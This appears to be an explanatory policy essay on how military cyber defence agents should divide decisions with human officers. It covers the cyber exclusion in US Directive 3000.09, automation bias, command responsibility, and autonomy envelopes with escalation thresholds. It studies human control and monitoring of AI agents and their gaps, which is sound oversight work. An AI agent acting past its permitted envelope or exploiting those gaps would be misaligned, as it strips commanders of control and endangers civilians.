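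Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. They must also approve a weapon again if its algorithms, intended targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. Several kinds of weapon are exempt, including supervised systems that defend a base or a crewed vehicle against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, as long as the systems target objects and not people. The drafters evidently accepted that a defender sometimes has no time to approve each response.

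None of this applies to cyber agents, because the directive excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". The Congressional Research Service confirmed in March 2026 that the exclusion still stood. Liivoja and Väljataga trace it to the drafting of the original directive, when officials left cyber out because they were short of time and the subject was already complicated enough.

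Even if the exclusion were deleted, option D might escape the senior review. The directive also exempts autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, under the department's separate policy on non-lethal weapons. Officials might put option D in that category, at least if they overlooked the clinic's patients. The general rule on human judgment would still apply.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text, so the 2023 version is still the best guide to the policy. The memorandum calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command", which it defines as a succession of individuals. That definition excludes agents from the chain, but it doesn't stop a person in the chain from giving broad instructions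 to an agent.

The directive allows weapons that select and engage targets without further human input, provided they pass the review or are exempt from it. A Pentagon official described it more strictly in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The official may have meant only that a human was involved somewhere. An engineer who took the statement literally would build an approval button that the directive doesn't require.

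Cyber weapons have their own testing rules. The Department of War, as the Defense Department is now called, issued *Test and Evaluation of Cyberspace Effects and Enabling Capabilities* in July 2026. It covers any code, including AI, that uses decision logic to cause an attack effect. Testers must consider possible harm to other people's systems, the risk of misuse, and whether an outsider could take over the tool. These rules would cover an agent built to carry out D, but ordinarily not one that only isolates its owner's machines.

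The testing instruction has no rule on human judgment like the one in the directive. In an emergency, a combatant commander can waive some of the tests, though not all. For tools used under Cyber Command's authority, he has to request the waiver from that command, whose request form allows an indefinite waiver. A commander could therefore field an attack agent without a completed test of its effects on civilians, when he also has the least time to supervise it.

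According to Basumallik and colleagues, the July 2026 House draft of the annual defense bill would require procedures to identify the people responsible for "authorizing, supervising, and terminating" the use of force by autonomous systems. Having a single "human in the loop" could leave two of those three jobs unassigned. The Senate draft would ban the military from using AI to plan attacks without appropriate levels of human judgment, but NOTUS notes that it doesn't specify what that judgment would involve.

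AI companies have tried to set limits too. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic in February and March, after the company rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. The June memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially modify a system they depend on without the government's approval. A commander shouldn't count on the supplier's model to refuse D. A commander who wants a person to decide has to put that requirement in the ROE and the gate.

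### Other governments, the ICRC and the UN

America's allies use different words for a similarly flexible standard. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, British policy calls for "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". A programmer can't tell from any of these phrases whether the agent should wait for a person's answer before acting.

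The ICRC's 2021 position on autonomous weapons would ban systems that target people and systems whose effects their users can't adequately predict. It would limit other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, and to situations without civilians present. It would also restrict the duration, area and scale of their use, and require that a person be able to intervene in time. The ICRC wrote this mainly about weapons that use physical force, but a drafter can apply the same limits to servers. An agent could not target a rented server that also hosts a clinic's systems, because the server is at most military by use and has a civilian user. Most computers that an enemy uses would also be excluded, because they are not military by nature.

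Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under a UN treaty on conventional weapons. In 2019, the group of experts that leads the talks adopted principles, including that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because accountability can't pass to a machine. In 2023, the UN secretary-general and the president of the ICRC called for a binding treaty by 2026. According to The Cove, 42 states said in a joint statement to the group in September 2025 that they were ready to start negotiating from its existing draft.

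Even a treaty might not cover cyber agents. Liivoja and Väljataga write that the experts "studiously avoided" the idea of an autonomous cyber weapon, although they discussed protecting physical weapons from hackers. A parallel UN group on cyber security noted that autonomous features could make technology less predictable and cause mistrust. When the book came out in 2021, neither forum had taken responsibility for the question.

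In Lima in November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Their statement doesn't cover cyber agents, and extending it to them would raise the question of what counts as control. An officer who approves every action has some control, and so does one who wrote the agent's rule six months earlier. Unless the two governments agreed on which kind of control they meant, either could deploy an agent that strikes back without human approval and still claim to be complying.

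### What Army Cyber Command lets its agents decide

Army Cyber Command has not yet let any agent accept risk by itself, according to its commander, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, in TechRadar's *US Army trains AI agents for cyber missions as humans keep control*. Commanders look at the safeguards around each mission and decide which tasks to hand over to agents.

The arrangement is meant to change. Ceder quotes Eubank as saying staff watch the agents "daily and weekly" to decide what to let them do on their own. There is pressure to move quickly. Lt. Gen. Jeth Rey, the Army's deputy chief of staff for networks, told TechRadar's source that the Army still defends its network at human speed while its adversaries operate at machine speed.

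Risk is a sensible place to draw the line, but it permits more autonomy than it may seem to. Isolating a logistics computer always carries some risk that the brigade needs it. A commander who sets the threshold, the protected list and the hourly limit has already accepted that risk. Eubank's statement would therefore still be true if an agent could isolate machines all night without anyone watching.

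Loosening limits as agents build a good record works best for actions they take often and that people can check afterwards. After 5,000 isolations, a commander knows how many were mistakes, but he learns very little from them about whether the agent can judge a shared server abroad. He is also unlikely to collect a useful record for option D, because such attacks should be rare and their damage may be invisible from outside. An agent's permissions for each type of action should therefore depend on its record with that type.

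### How well people supervise fast systems

Keeping a person in charge helps only if they notice the machine's mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine recommends, or to overlook a problem because the machine hasn't reported it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested both in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students monitored gauges in a simple flight simulator, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, students with the aid responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students with only the gauges. When the aid recommended something wrong, about 65% of responses followed it, even though the gauges showed the error.

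Suppose a watch officer has to review 1,000 proposals in an eight-hour shift, or one about every 29 seconds, and 20 of them are wrong. If he followed wrong advice as often as those students did, he would approve 13 of the 20, and the log would show a human approval for each. A trained officer may well do better than a student, but he will also be more tired, and checking who uses a server takes longer than reading a gauge.

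During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air defense batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The crew that hit the Tornado believed they were defending themselves against a missile. A British inquiry found that the contributing factors included the battery's rules of engagement, the crew's training, and the software's broad criteria for recognizing missiles. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found in 2005 that the batteries operated largely automatically and that their crews had learned to trust the software. Designers had prepared the system for heavy missile attacks, but most of what flew over Iraq was friendly.

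A cyber defense agent could face the same mismatch. If its designers prepare it for thousands of simultaneous attacks, they will teach its supervisors not to intervene, and the supervisors will still have that habit when there are few attacks and the agent proposes to disable a shared server.

Training can help officers supervise AI, but a short introductory course could make them worse at it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly reluctant to use its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance leveled off among those who knew more.

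A commander can measure how well his officers supervise. Airport security software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary luggage to see whether screeners spot them. An agent's interface could similarly show officers proposals that staff know to be wrong, and withdraw them before they take effect. If an officer catches only 20 of 50, his approval isn't much of a safeguard, and the commander should send him fewer cases with more information about each. A low catch rate is also a reason to automate option A, because every isolation the officer doesn't have to approve leaves him more time for the server.

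### Who answers for a mistake

If an agent takes the clinic's records offline, the responsible state is fairly easy to identify. Under Article 7 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. An agent is a tool those forces use, so the state can't avoid responsibility by showing that the agent broke its ROE.

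*Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) argues that sovereignty and attribution depend on identifiable human intent, which a fast automatic response may lack. This seems overstated for military agents, since a state can violate another's sovereignty without meaning to. The argument is more convincing for private power companies, the paper's main subject, because a company's actions don't automatically count as the state's.

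It is harder to hold an individual responsible. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be guilty of his subordinates' war crimes if three conditions are met:

- he had effective control over them;
- he knew or should have known what they were doing;
- he failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it.

Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias discuss autonomous cyber weapons and command responsibility in their chapter of Liivoja and Väljataga. Parts of the doctrine fit well. A commander controls an agent more completely than he controls a platoon, and test results showing that the agent tends to leave its network would be good evidence that he should have known it might do so. But the doctrine depends on a crime by a subordinate, and most war crimes require intent. A court would have to treat software as a subordinate capable of committing a crime, or find another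 basis for the charge. The law also expects a commander to punish offending subordinates, which makes no sense for software, though retraining the agent or switching it off might serve the purpose.

Prosecutors could instead charge the commander for his own conduct if he released the agent knowing it would hit civilians. Carelessness would be harder to prosecute, because the International Criminal Court's statute generally requires intent and knowledge. The remaining option is military discipline, which in many countries can punish an officer for neglecting his duty. Investigators would then need to know who set the threshold, who approved the server and who was on watch. The Pentagon official quoted by NOTUS places responsibility with "the human operator and the chain of command". A gate that records a name with every rule and approval would show who in that chain made each decision.

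Decision-makers are also accountable to parliament and voters. In another chapter of the same book, Ashley Deeks asks whether cyber autonomy will undercut democratic accountability. She argues that legislatures already struggle to influence small, secret operations that need no troops or special funding, and often learn of them only afterwards. Autonomy could make this worse, because an agent may start an exchange with another state before the responsible minister, let alone parliament, knows about it.

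US law offers a partial remedy by requiring the Pentagon to notify Congress within 48 hours of a sensitive military cyber operation. Two agents responding to each other every second could exchange more than 170,000 actions in that time. Basumallik and colleagues describe a newer provision that requires notice within 30 days when the Pentagon waives Directive 3000.09, but the directive doesn't cover cyber agents, so they don't need a waiver.

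Setting an agent's rules in advance could give elected representatives more influence over it than they have over human operators, if the government showed them the text. A parliamentary committee can't review 10,000 decisions a day, but it could read a two-page set of permissions in a closed session and object before the agent uses them.

### Where to divide the decisions

Yazdinejad and colleagues offer a practical scheme for dividing decisions between agents and people. They designed it for power grids, where a defender may have milliseconds to isolate a substation. An "autonomy envelope" lists what the agent may do alone, what it must never touch, how long it may act before a person renews its authority, and what it falls back on if its sensors fail. An "escalation threshold" sets the point at which it must ask or reduce its own powers. In simplified form, the agent escalates if

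time > limit, **or** confidence < minimum, **or** risk > maximum, **or** outside effect > maximum.

The "or" means that high confidence can't compensate for a large effect on someone else's network. The scheme also escalates decisions to widen a block or deceive an intruder, even though both can be internal measures. Its weak point is the value for outside effect, because an agent that doesn't know about the clinic could enter zero and carry on. The gate has to treat an unknown effect as exceeding the maximum.

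Others have proposed or used different dividing lines. The NATO research group's limit depends on the location of the computer, and the Army's IRON requirements ask for an undo function. Obama's 2012 directive made approval depend on expected consequences. Stroppa would let agents take steps that are unfriendly but lawful. Each line requires different knowledge, and each fails in a different kind of case:

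| Dividing line | What the agent must know | A case it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Who owns the machine | An army computer that orders supplies for a refugee camp |
| Reversibility | Whether it can undo the action | A brief outage that delays a patient's treatment |
| Civilian effect | Who depends on the machine | A shared server whose users nobody has identified |
| Legal uncertainty | Whether governments agree that the action is lawful | A clearly lawful action based on a false report |

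Location is the easiest criterion for software to check, so it makes a good first test. Any action outside the defender's network should go to a person. Inside the network, the commander can use reversibility and civilian effect to decide which machines belong on the protected list. The agent can't be left to handle legal uncertainty, since it would have to recognize a dispute among governments and then take a side. Lawyers can mark the disputed actions in advance, and the gate can send those to a person.

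Applied to the server case, these tests give the following division:

| Option | Who decides | When | On what information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: isolate the 40 machines | The commander sets the rule and the agent applies it; the watch officer handles protected machines and anything over the hourly limit | Before the attack, with a review of the results every day | The inventory, what each machine does, the detector's measured error rate |
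| B: block the traffic at the boundary | The commander authorizes blocks on single addresses; the watch officer approves wider ones | Before the attack for single addresses, otherwise during it | Traffic records, and which of the army's own services use the address |
| C: clean civilian machines | A court or a minister for machines at home; the host government for those abroad | Before each operation, with a check after each batch | Tests of the command, the machines' locations, the legal basis in each country |
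| D: disable the server | In peacetime, ministers, who should ask the host government first; in war, the authorized officer, for this server only | Hours beforehand at most, with a fresh check of its users just before | Who controls the malware, whether B has failed, who uses the server, the likely harm to the clinic, a lawyer's opinion |

For option D in wartime, the agent can still gather the traffic records, search for the server's other users, draft the request and carry out the approved action at the best moment. The officer needs to see what the agent couldn't find as well as what it found. "No other users identified" might mean that the agent looked everywhere or that it checked only public certificates.

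When nobody answers, the agent can still continue with A and B under its standing permissions, but C and D should wait. If the malware starts wiping machines during a relief operation and B would cut the network's only link to the supply ships, a delay of 20 minutes might lead to more deaths than an outage at the clinic. A commander who foresees this can have a second officer on call, arrange another route to the ships, or ask ministers beforehand for a decision about this server. If he has done none of these things, the agent still can't tell which delay is worse, because it doesn't know how many patients are waiting at the clinic.
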